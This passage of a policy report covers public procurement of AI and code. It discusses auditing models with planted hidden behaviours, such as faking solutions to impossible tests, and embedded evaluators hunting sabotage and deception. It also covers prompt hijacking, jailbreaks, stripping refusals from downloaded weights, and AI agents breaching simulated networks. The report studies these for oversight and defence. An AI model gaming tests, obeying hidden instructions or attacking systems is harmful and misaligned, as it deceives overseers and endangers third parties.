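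One model gave sceptical answers about AI regulation, but only when a user asked about specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in eight. With another internal tool, a language model trained to describe activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But with two of the tools that only varied the prompts, it succeeded in 15.

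A clue is also useless if the investigator doesn't recognise it. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found components for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

These results are good evidence that access to internals doesn't automatically improve an audit, but weaker evidence about what a skilled person could do. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use such tools better. Their comparison left out retraining and gradient searches. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than faults that develop by accident during training, because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces in a model.

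A buyer could use those traces. Julian Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompt-based methods did. An agency that buys a reseller's altered version of an open-weight model could download the original and make the same comparison. For most other purposes, it would do better to first ask the supplier for more flexible prompting, which is a smaller concession than handing over weights.

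### What governments learned from downloadable models

Governments can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has evaluated several from Chinese developers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

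Results on safeguards are more useful to a purchasing officer than a capability ranking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models in the comparison. But it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. Hijacking means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so that the agent acts against its user. An office that uses a model to read claimants' letters needs to know how easily a letter could hijack it.

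The evaluators learned these things by observing the models' behavior, without studying their internals. They can run many of the same tests on closed-weight models if the developer gives them access. TechInformed reported that in a simulated attack on a company network, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. Four closed-weight models had completed the whole exercise in earlier evaluations.

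Public weights mainly made the governments independent of the developer. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 as soon as its weights came out, in the same way as other open-weight models. Once the weights were public, the developer couldn't withdraw access or replace the model during testing. A university could also repeat the government's tests on the same file and challenge the results.

Central testing could also spare small agencies the work. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with GSA to support evaluation when the government buys models for USAi, a federal AI platform. An agency could use CAISI's results without seeing the weights, which fits the federal preference for documents and tests.

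### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers of closed-weight models have started to give outsiders more access. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, remote access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could use a "railfree" version as well as the final one, and read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer (METR, 2026). METR did not receive the weights, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results.

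A month later, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo Research argued that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic had said it would set up a similar programme.

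Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work on those terms. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators examine the evidence and report their conclusions. The six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company cannot veto their findings.

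OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four organisations. The table draws on their announcements and on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the terms. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Evaluator and host | What it may examine | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require some redactions |
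| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, internal tests of their behaviour, past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on unreleased models |
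| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

The OpenAI projects are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that starts in early December, and says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see the parts withheld from the public.

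Critics said OpenAI had broken its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

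METR's first results from Anthropic show how useful this kind of access can be, and how much the public may still have to take on trust. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

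METR could say in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it included a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. These terms were better than those of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, under which the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic, and did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

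These arrangements show government buyers that a developer can let outsiders study a model's internals, training data and checkpoints while keeping the weights on its own computers. But the evaluators are looking for sabotage and deception, not wrong advice about benefits, so most of a buyer's questions remain unanswered. A department can read the published reports but can't choose what the evaluators investigate.

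### Is the inspected model the one in use?

If an inspector finds that a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in poor English, the inspector can't tell from the weights whether the cause was the original training text, the later fine-tuning or the people who rated its answers. Any practical inspection of the weights would also miss some planted flaws, so it still matters who trained the model.

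The inspected model may also differ from the one that answers the public. An agency that hosts its own copy can easily check this by comparing the digital fingerprint of its file with that of the file the inspectors examined. An agency that rents a model never sees the file, so it has to trust that any fingerprint the supplier provides matches the model that is running.

If the inspectors have kept access to the inspected copy, the agency can still send the same questions to it and to the live service and compare the answers. Small differences prove little, because the same weights can produce slightly different answers on different computers. A hosting company may also round the weights to save memory, which can alter the model's behaviour even though the model keeps the same name.

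Larger differences still take many questions to confirm. Suppose the inspected copy gives wrong advice in 2% of answers and the live service in 4%. The agency would need to send about 1,100 questions to each to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap was more than luck. If a fault appeared once in 10,000 answers from the inspected copy and twice in 10,000 from the live service, the agency would need to send more than 200,000 questions to each.

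Even if the models match, an agency that has paid for an inspection of the weights must still test the whole chatbot that claimants will use, and retest it whenever the system prompt, filters or documents change.

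## Does publishing government code help attackers and cheats?

Many more people can read ordinary source code than can test a language model's weights, including people who want to misuse the code. Officials who oppose publishing code worry that attackers will find security flaws faster. They also worry that claimants will learn how a rule or risk score works and change their answers to suit it. In 2026, parts of the British state openly disagreed about the danger from attackers.

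### NHS England closes its repositories

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had published much of its software on GitHub. Its own service standard required new code to be open and reusable (Näder, 2026, *Public code does not stay public by itself*). In spring 2026, NHS England told staff to make every repository (the online folder that holds a program's code) private by default from May 11. Teams had until May 6 to request an exemption, which an internal engineering board had to approve, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*.

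According to the instruction, public repositories reveal how systems are designed and configured, and AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos had become much better at reading large amounts of code. A spokesperson called the restriction temporary and said it would apply to "some" code while NHS England assessed the new models. Saif Abed, a cybersecurity adviser, told Digital Health News this was a sensible temporary step, but he expected a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to deal with it.

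A pause is the most defensible version of the policy. If a new tool can find flaws in days that used to take months to find, an organisation with a lot of old software may reasonably want to run the tool itself first. NHS England may also have known of particular flaws. According to *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest analysis for OpenSSF, an industry group on open-source security, NHS England acted after receiving reports of vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos for defensive work. But NHS England published no threat model, so outsiders can't judge how serious the flaws were.

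AI may not have been the only reason. NHS England had already taken down its open-source policy pages in December 2025, months before anyone outside Anthropic was testing Mythos. It described this as a routine clean-up of its website. But Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* cites an unnamed source who attributed the removal to security concerns and doubts about whether the organisation had the capacity to maintain open-source software.

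### The Government Digital Service disagrees

On May 14, three days after the NHS deadline, the Government Digital Service advised departments to keep their code open by default. Its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, does not name NHS England but criticises "blanket closure in response to uncertainty".

The Government Digital Service accepts in the guidance that source code can help an attacker by reducing guesswork and speeding up the search for flaws, and that AI may increase this advantage. But it considers that the advantage usually matters little compared with whether a flaw exists and how quickly someone repairs it. An attacker without the code can still probe the running service, bombard it with malformed input or analyse any program that users download.

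Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to find a flaw with the code and 60 days by probing without it, and a department starts looking for the flaw on the same day. Keeping the code secret protects the department only if it needs between 30 and 60 days to find and repair the flaw. A faster department is safe even if the code is published, and a slower one is exposed even if it isn't. If AI cuts the attacker's times to three days with the code and six without, secrecy helps only a department that needs between three and six days, and few departments work that fast.

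This argument depends on AI speeding up both kinds of attack. If AI cut the search to three days with the code but left probing without it at 60 days, secrecy would protect many more departments. The guidance bases its judgment on "user research" and gives no measurements of either kind of attack.

It does allow exceptions. A team that wants to keep code closed should write a short threat model stating who the attacker is, what publication would add and how harm would realistically follow. Exceptions should be narrow, time-limited and periodically reapproved. A team can't keep code closed to make up for slow repairs or for a system that nobody owns. It should fix or retire the system instead.

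That is sensible in the long run, but it leaves a problem for a team that has just found 50 flaws and needs a month to fix them. Closing the code temporarily might help, but it achieves little if someone has already copied it, and the guidance notes that researchers or attackers may have copied even obscure repositories. It also warns that closure can become permanent, because code kept private becomes harder to publish safely over time.

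### The repositories have not reopened

Eden (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, reported in mid-May that a friend had archived all of the NHS repositories. Eden, who used to lead work on open technology at the NHS, opposed their closure, and a petition against it had attracted more than 2,000 signatures. In August, List (2026), in *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)*, described a public archive of deleted government repositories. It contained mostly website material, data analysis and odd pieces of server code, with few obvious secrets.

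By May 17, reported counts of the closed repositories ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850, according to OpenSSF, and many others were still public. On November 23, Näder wrote that there was no sign of a reversal. At least 152 more repositories had disappeared from four NHS-related organisations since the start of September, and about a third had gone since May. Näder works for FSFE, which campaigns for public code, but anyone can check the list of missing repositories he cites.

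The withdrawn material includes code for vaccination and screening services and code that produces health statistics. An attacker might learn something useful from the code for a vaccination booking service, but would learn much less from a script that adds up published figures. A threat model for each repository would have distinguished these risks.

The Government Digital Service apparently could not make NHS England follow its advice. OpenSSF attributes this to NHS England's independence and to inconsistent enforcement of government standards. Other bodies did the opposite. In September the housing ministry published the code of its system for managing Homes for Ukraine data (Stevens, 2026, *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source*).

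### How much does source code help an AI find flaws?

The UK government's cyber coordination centre held weekly hackathons at which teams from nine departments used AI models to scan public code repositories. The teams reported 407 findings, including ways to bypass a login and to run an attacker's commands on a government computer, according to *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026). The models could trace a weakness from one service to another, which traditional scanners can't do.

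An attacker could afford to run the same scans as the project. The AI usage cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, though this excludes the wages of the people who set up the scans and checked the results, and some of the findings were already known.

Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security company ControlPlane did something similar from outside government. He used two of Anthropic's Claude models to examine 349 public codebases from 33 public bodies, and found problems in two-thirds of them. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) put the number of serious flaws at more than 100. In the worst case described in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026), the Planning Inspectorate had left a working Microsoft credential on GitHub for 18 months. It gave access to all of the inspectorate's SharePoint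 sites, where staff store and share documents.

The guidance says that publishing code does not create weaknesses, but publishing a working password does. It assumes that teams keep passwords out of their code, and at least one team did not. The inspectorate had to cancel the password because making the repository private would not have stopped anyone who had already copied it.

These results also weaken an earlier objection to publication, that hardly anyone reads government code. One researcher with commercial AI models can now examine hundreds of programs. A researcher who finds a flaw can warn the department, as Nesbitt-Smith did, but a criminal can read the same code and not report the flaws they find.

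AI can also find flaws without source code. In 2025 an automated tool from XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform that pays for reports of security flaws, largely by testing live services from outside. AISI used AI to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own cloud systems, and got more conclusive results from automated probing and attacks guided by a person than from methods that took less human effort.

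These exercises examined different systems, so they can't show how many of the 407 findings a model would have made by probing alone. The government could find out by giving one team a service's code and another team only the running service, then comparing what each team finds and how long it takes. Until it does, the advice to stay open rests on a plausible judgment about how much access to the code helps attackers.

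### Do departments repair flaws fast enough?

The hackathon teams fixed every critical or high-risk flaw they considered exploitable, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited one. This is encouraging because attackers could read the same code, though a careful attacker might leave no evidence. But these teams had special support, and even they found that AI flagged possible flaws faster than people could check them.

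Other departments may cope less well. The NAO, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported in *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* that 2024 data showed departments were not meeting their responsibility to be resilient against cyberattacks. Departments said shortages of money and staff were holding back the bodies they oversee. Matt Caswell runs OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software. In *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* (2026), he argues that open-source projects also need more skilled people to investigate and act on the vulnerabilities AI finds.

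Unpublished code also needs repairs, and closing every repository would not fix the flaws already found in government systems. On December 1, The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) reported that AI models had identified 1,300 vulnerabilities in the systems of 18 departments.

An agency usually has to rely on the supplier to fix a commercial product. If the agency published the product's code and an outsider found a flaw, everyone using the product would be at risk until the supplier released a fix. An agency that wants to publish such code should first get the supplier to agree to a deadline for fixing flaws.

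### Can people game a rule they can read?

Gaming means changing what you do or declare to get a better result from a rule. In Colombia, for example, the government used a poverty score to decide which households qualified for welfare programmes. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that scores began to cluster just below the eligibility cut-off when the government released the formula to local officials. The cluster was larger where mayors faced closer elections, which suggests that officials were altering scores to win votes.

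This case supports secrecy less than it first seems to. The people who abused the formula were officials, who might need it to do their jobs even if the public never saw it. The manipulation was also smaller in places with more newspapers and active community organisations, so outside scrutiny may have helped limit it.

Tax returns suggest that people are most likely to misreport facts that no one else reports. The economist Emmanuel Saez found in 2010 that self-employed Americans clustered around the income at which a tax credit for low earners first reaches its maximum. Employees did not, probably because their employers also report their wages to the tax authority. Congress could hardly keep the credit's rules secret, since people need them to claim it. Checking declarations against another source works better than secrecy, and France has moved in this direction by filling in benefit claimants'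 incomes automatically.

Many characteristics in a risk score are hard to fake. A claimant can't change their age, and an office can check the number of children against birth records. Lone parenthood is easier to lie about. In the earlier example, a lone parent could halve their odds by inventing a partner, but would probably lose benefits. Someone who hides a real partner to get more money would double their odds. When the same facts determine both the payment and the score, a claimant who lies to lower their score often loses money.

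Anyone who knew that the old French score counted logins and emails could easily have lowered their score. But these factors were also among the hardest to justify, so an agency would do better to remove them than to hide them.

Thresholds for checks are different, because knowing one can make cheating safe. Suppose an office checks every claim for rent above 900 a month. A tenant who pays 700 and knows the threshold can claim 890 and gain 2,280 a year. If the office also checks 5% of the other claims at random, the tenant has a 95% chance of keeping the money. The fine would have to exceed about 43,000 to make the lie unprofitable on average:

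```
0.95 * 2,280 = 0.05 * fine
fine = 43,320
```

Few benefit offices could impose such a fine, though the risk of a criminal record might deter people sooner. The office therefore has good reason to keep the 900 secret. It could still show the figure to an inspector in confidence, and publish the old one after replacing it.

France should soon have better evidence on whether publishing a score helps people cheat, because Cnaf has published its current one. If claimants are gaming it, Cnaf's yearly random checks should find more overpayments among households with low scores than they did before publication.

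### What to withhold

| Item | Publish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access keys | No, and keep them out of private code too | Anyone who copies one can use it |
| Internal network addresses and administrators' login pages | No | They help an attacker and don't help a claimant check a decision |
| Amount or score that triggers a check | Usually not while in use | A cheat can stay just below it |
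| Income limits and payment amounts | Yes | Claimants need them to work out what the state owes them |
| Code that applies a benefit rule | Yes, unless a specific threat model shows a serious risk | Outsiders can compare it with the regulation |
| Characteristics and weights in a simple risk score | Usually | Many are hard to change or costly to lie about |

An agency can withhold the first three items and still publish nearly everything a claimant's lawyer needs to check a payment. It has to separate them from the rest of the code before the first release, which may take weeks for an old program with passwords and thresholds scattered through it. The agency should also check the program's earlier versions, because GitHub normally keeps them alongside the current one.

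## Does access to the weights of capable models raise the risk of misuse or theft?

Someone who gets the weights of a highly capable language model can use them to attack other people's systems, whereas the code of a benefits program shows a reader how to attack or cheat only that program. The people at risk from the model may have nothing to do with the purchase. For example, a criminal could use a downloaded copy to steal patient records from a hospital that never bought the model.

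Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. A developer who finds that a published model helps attackers can't get the copies back, whereas a department that finds a fault in its published benefit program can correct it and stop using the old version. The weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so they fit on one external drive. Running a model that large takes expensive chips, but attackers can rent those by the hour. In July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry groups that support open weights, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, acknowledged that modified versions of a released model are difficult to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

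Anyone with the weights also escapes the developer's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter prompts and outputs, and watch for customers who keep making such requests. OpenAI tested its Astra model with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals, and reported that it refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some requests still get through, but OpenAI can see the refused ones and restrict the account that sent them. Someone running the weights on their own computer can train the refusals away, leave out the filters and try as often as they like without the developer noticing.

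### What the leading models can do

Recent tests make these worries more serious. AISI built Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far, without deliberately leaving a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

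The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. A real company's security staff might have noticed the intruder and shut it out.

AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and points out that the results don't reflect how the public versions perform with safeguards on. But the results are a fair guide to what a thief could do with the weights, because a thief would have no reason to keep the safeguards.

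### How soon will open-weight models catch up?

Nobody can download either Astra model, so the risk of misuse depends largely on how soon a downloadable model will be as good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed-weight ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on benchmarks with public data and eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind, which is closer to the figure for private benchmarks.

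The private benchmarks are probably a better guide to the danger, because developers may have trained their models on the public questions. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026. If the gap stays at eight to ten months, an open-weight model will match it between July and September 2027. If the gap is only four months, an open-weight model will match it in March 2027.

Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability may differ from their average lag. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, completed it in one of ten attempts after evaluators gave it initial access to the network, TechInformed reported. An open-weight model therefore succeeded once about three months later, though it was still far from reliable.

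According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 scored far below the leading US models' average of about 76% on a test of 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. But its safeguards did not stop it from writing attack code or helping with simulated attacks, so an attacker could have used its full ability without removing them.

### What attackers do with open models now

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026. Attackers used ready-made software that lets AI agents probe a system, running it on cheap open models or on closed ones, with access bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC did not say how many attacks used each, so it is unclear from its report how much of the rise is due to published weights.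 Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground marketplaces that sell jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services. Some of this trade would continue even if nobody published another model.

The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also "noisy", and so easy to detect, though future tools may be quieter. This is reassuring for a well-run network, but less so for the many public bodies short of money and security staff.

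Open models can make familiar weaknesses more dangerous, as an experiment with the browser Firefox shows. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its source code before users receive the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone who can do this can attack users in the days before they update. A department that publishes its code should therefore install each security fix on its own servers before publishing it.

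### Can developers remove the dangerous knowledge?

Moonshot tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less useful to attackers by removing cyberattack material from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point increase.

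Removing material from a model's training data is harder to reverse than training the model to refuse. Someone who downloads the weights can undo the refusals, but to restore the missing knowledge they would have to collect the material and train the model on it, which takes more skill and money. However, much of what makes a model good at hacking is general programming skill, and a developer who removed that would lose most of its customers. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights have been public since November 4, so an attacker can now download a model far better at hacking than the one Moonshot released in July.

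### Does a confidential copy add a risk of theft?

Even when inspection is confidential, every copy of the weights kept outside the developer gives thieves another target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the US research institute RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, including bribing its staff and exploiting flaws in its software. It describes five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The report recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. A rule that sent every version of a frontier model to every department that used it would spread copies across more systems and give more people access.

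Suppose a developer and 20 departments each hold a copy, and each has a 1% chance of losing it to thieves in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 19%, compared with 1% if only the developer had a copy. Departments may also be easier targets, because a housing office can't spend as much on security as a leading AI company. If each department's risk is 3%, the total rises to 46%:

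```
1 - 0.99^21          = 0.19
1 - 0.99 * 0.97^20   = 0.46
```

These percentages are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones. But the comparison shows why the number of copies matters, since a single theft gives the thief a permanent copy.

Inspection at the supplier's premises or through remote access avoids creating another copy of the weights, but the supplier has to give more people access, and a spy could bribe a reviewer or steal a login. The damage would usually be smaller than if the weights were stolen, because the supplier can cancel a stolen login as soon as it notices the theft. The supplier should also make sure nobody can use the login to download the weights.

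Rivals can sometimes copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. According to Forkast, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, has alleged that Moonshot secretly distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. If he is right, keeping Fable's weights secret did not prevent Moonshot from copying some of its abilities. The original weights would still be worth stealing, though, because distillation produces only an imitation.

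### Would a purchasing rule make things worse?

A purchasing rule adds to the risk of misuse or theft only if it puts weights somewhere they would not otherwise be. Attackers can already download the weights of Kimi K3, for example, so a department that buys a service built on it can let its reviewers examine the weights without helping attackers.

A rule could indirectly raise the risk of misuse. If a large government bought only models with published weights, a developer might publish weights to win a contract when it would otherwise have kept them private. Small developers that depend on public contracts are the most likely to do this, and their models probably wouldn't be among the most dangerous. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic is unlikely to publish the weights of its best model to win a contract for a benefits chatbot.

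If one of them did, publication would give attackers the model's abilities roughly four to ten months earlier, at the current gap. Defenders would lose that time, which is valuable only if they use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools, as Project Glasswing was meant to let them do.

Supporters of open weights reply that openness helps defenders too. Victoria Espinel, chief executive of the Business Software Alliance, wrote in August 2026 that open models have a role in cyber defence and that governments should pay for shared tools that help defenders test their systems (Espinel, 2026). In December, the Alliance urged US lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs among the benefits (Dille, 2026). The companies' July statement, which Microsoft published, adds that closed models can also be breached and can fail in ways that outsiders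 can't detect.

The argument for public weights is strongest for research. *AuditBench*, for example, could alter a model and study its internals without asking the developer, because the weights were public.

The benefit for cyber defence is less clear. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can usually try again if an agent makes a mistake, but patients may miss their appointments if a hospital's agent makes one while repairing a live system. Many defenders can also use closed-weight models, which are more capable. Open models help most where a public body can't send its code or security records to an outside company.

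### Four purchases

How much access is safe depends on what the agency is buying. The benefit program described earlier can't help anyone attack a hospital, but publishing it could expose security flaws in the benefits system itself. NHS England and the Government Digital Service disagree about this danger. Someone who stole a confidential copy would learn little that the regulation doesn't already state.

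The lone-parent risk score has no dangerous abilities either. If it leaked, the supplier might lose a trade secret and some claimants might change their answers, but the public would be in no more danger. An agency could protect its own copy as it does other confidential files.

For the third purchase, suppose a town council downloads a small open-weight model to summarise letters. The original weights are already public, so a thief who stole the council's copy would gain nothing. But if the council has fine-tuned the model on real letters, the new version might repeat parts of them, so the council should protect the new weights as carefully as the letters. The council also has to do some of the monitoring that a developer would do for a rented model, such as keeping logs in case an employee misuses the model.

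Now suppose a department rents GPT-6.2 Astra to do the same work. Publishing the weights would give everyone the hacking ability that AISI measured. A hostile state would have good reason to steal even a confidential copy, and few benefits offices could prevent it. Reviewers should therefore examine the model on OpenAI's computers. The department would lose little, since flexible prompting and tests of the whole chatbot would answer most of its questions about wrong advice.

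| Purchase | Risk added by publication | Risk added by a copy at the agency | Risk added by inspection at the supplier's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit rule | Attackers may find flaws in the benefits system | The supplier's code may leak | Very little |
| Risk score | Some claimants may game it | The supplier's trade secret may leak | Very little |
| Small open-weight model | None from the original weights, but a fine-tuned version may reveal letters | The fine-tuned version may leak | Very little |
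| Frontier model | Anyone can use it to attack others, and nobody can recall it | A thief could do the same | Someone may misuse a reviewer's access until the supplier stops them |

An agency shouldn't rely on a model's size or price to decide which row applies. Developers keep making smaller models more capable, so a model that a council can run in 2028 may be as good at hacking as the largest models of 2026. A council can't test for that itself, but AISI and CAISI publish results for some leading models. The council could ask whether the model is better at hacking than the best one anyone can already download. If it isn't, publishing the weights would give attackers little they don't already have.

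## Would suppliers agree, and could agencies use the access?

A safe way to inspect a model is useful only if suppliers will sell on those terms and the agency can find someone to do the inspecting. Suppliers warn that strict terms would drive them away. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reports that some suppliers said they might sell to the government outside GSA because of its AI clause, which is much milder than a demand for code or weights.

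Suppliers can make such warnings without acting on them, so what they have done is better evidence. Wisconsin's escrow law made voting-machine companies deposit their vote-counting code, and the state still had 11 voting systems in use in 2016. ES&S did not comply with California's review at first, but evidently did so when it stood to lose Los Angeles County as a customer. However, governments are almost the only customers for voting machines. A developer of language models has millions of other customers and could turn down a town with almost no loss of revenue.

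An agency can find out what inspection would cost by asking each bidder for two prices, one with inspection and one without. Suppose three firms bid $900,000, $950,000 and $1,000,000 without inspection. With inspection, the lowest bidder withdraws and the other two ask for $1,000,000 and $1,030,000. The agency would pay $100,000 more for inspection, half because the second firm raised its price and half because the lowest bidder withdrew. A rule that applies to every purchase could therefore be expensive even if most suppliers accept it willingly.

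### Which models could a government buy?

A rule that accepted only fully open language models would leave few to choose from. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* gives two examples: OLMo, from the US research institute Ai2, and Apertus, from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. The centre, CSCS (2026), announced Apertus 1.5 on July 24 and named public administration among its intended uses. The model's weights, data and training details are open, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*.

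Apertus has no licence fee, but an agency needs computers to run it. The version with 8 billion weights fits on one good graphics card, while the version with 70 billion needs expensive data-centre hardware.

The canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office handles personal documents in many languages, so it needs accurate translation and strong data protection. Apertus suits this work because about 40% of its training data is in languages other than English. Artificialy, a Ticino company that works extensively with the model, often prefers it for translating between Switzerland's national languages.

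Apertus looks less suitable for a benefits chatbot. The Zurich agency Liip tested it in ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions. Liip found that version 1.5 followed instructions better than its predecessor and more often declined to answer when it lacked information. But it still trailed commercial models on faithfulness, a measure of whether the sources support every part of an answer. A claimant who asks about a deadline needs an answer that the sources fully support. Liip has not used Apertus in any client's project.

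One of the wrong answers, about Zurich's population, occurred partly because the software around the model had failed to find the latest figures. Someone who inspected only the weights would have missed that.

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimated that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best US models when it came out in 2025. The best open-weight models are much closer to the US models. Openness accounts for some of the difference, because the Apertus team uses only public data that copyright law allows it to use, while commercial developers often use licensed or undisclosed data. The team also has far less computing power than a large company. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), one of the project's leaders said the project was not trying to compete with private companies' frontier models.

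| What the rule demands | Language models that qualify | Main disadvantage for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Full openness | A few, such as Apertus and OLMo | Weaker reasoning and programming, at least in Apertus |
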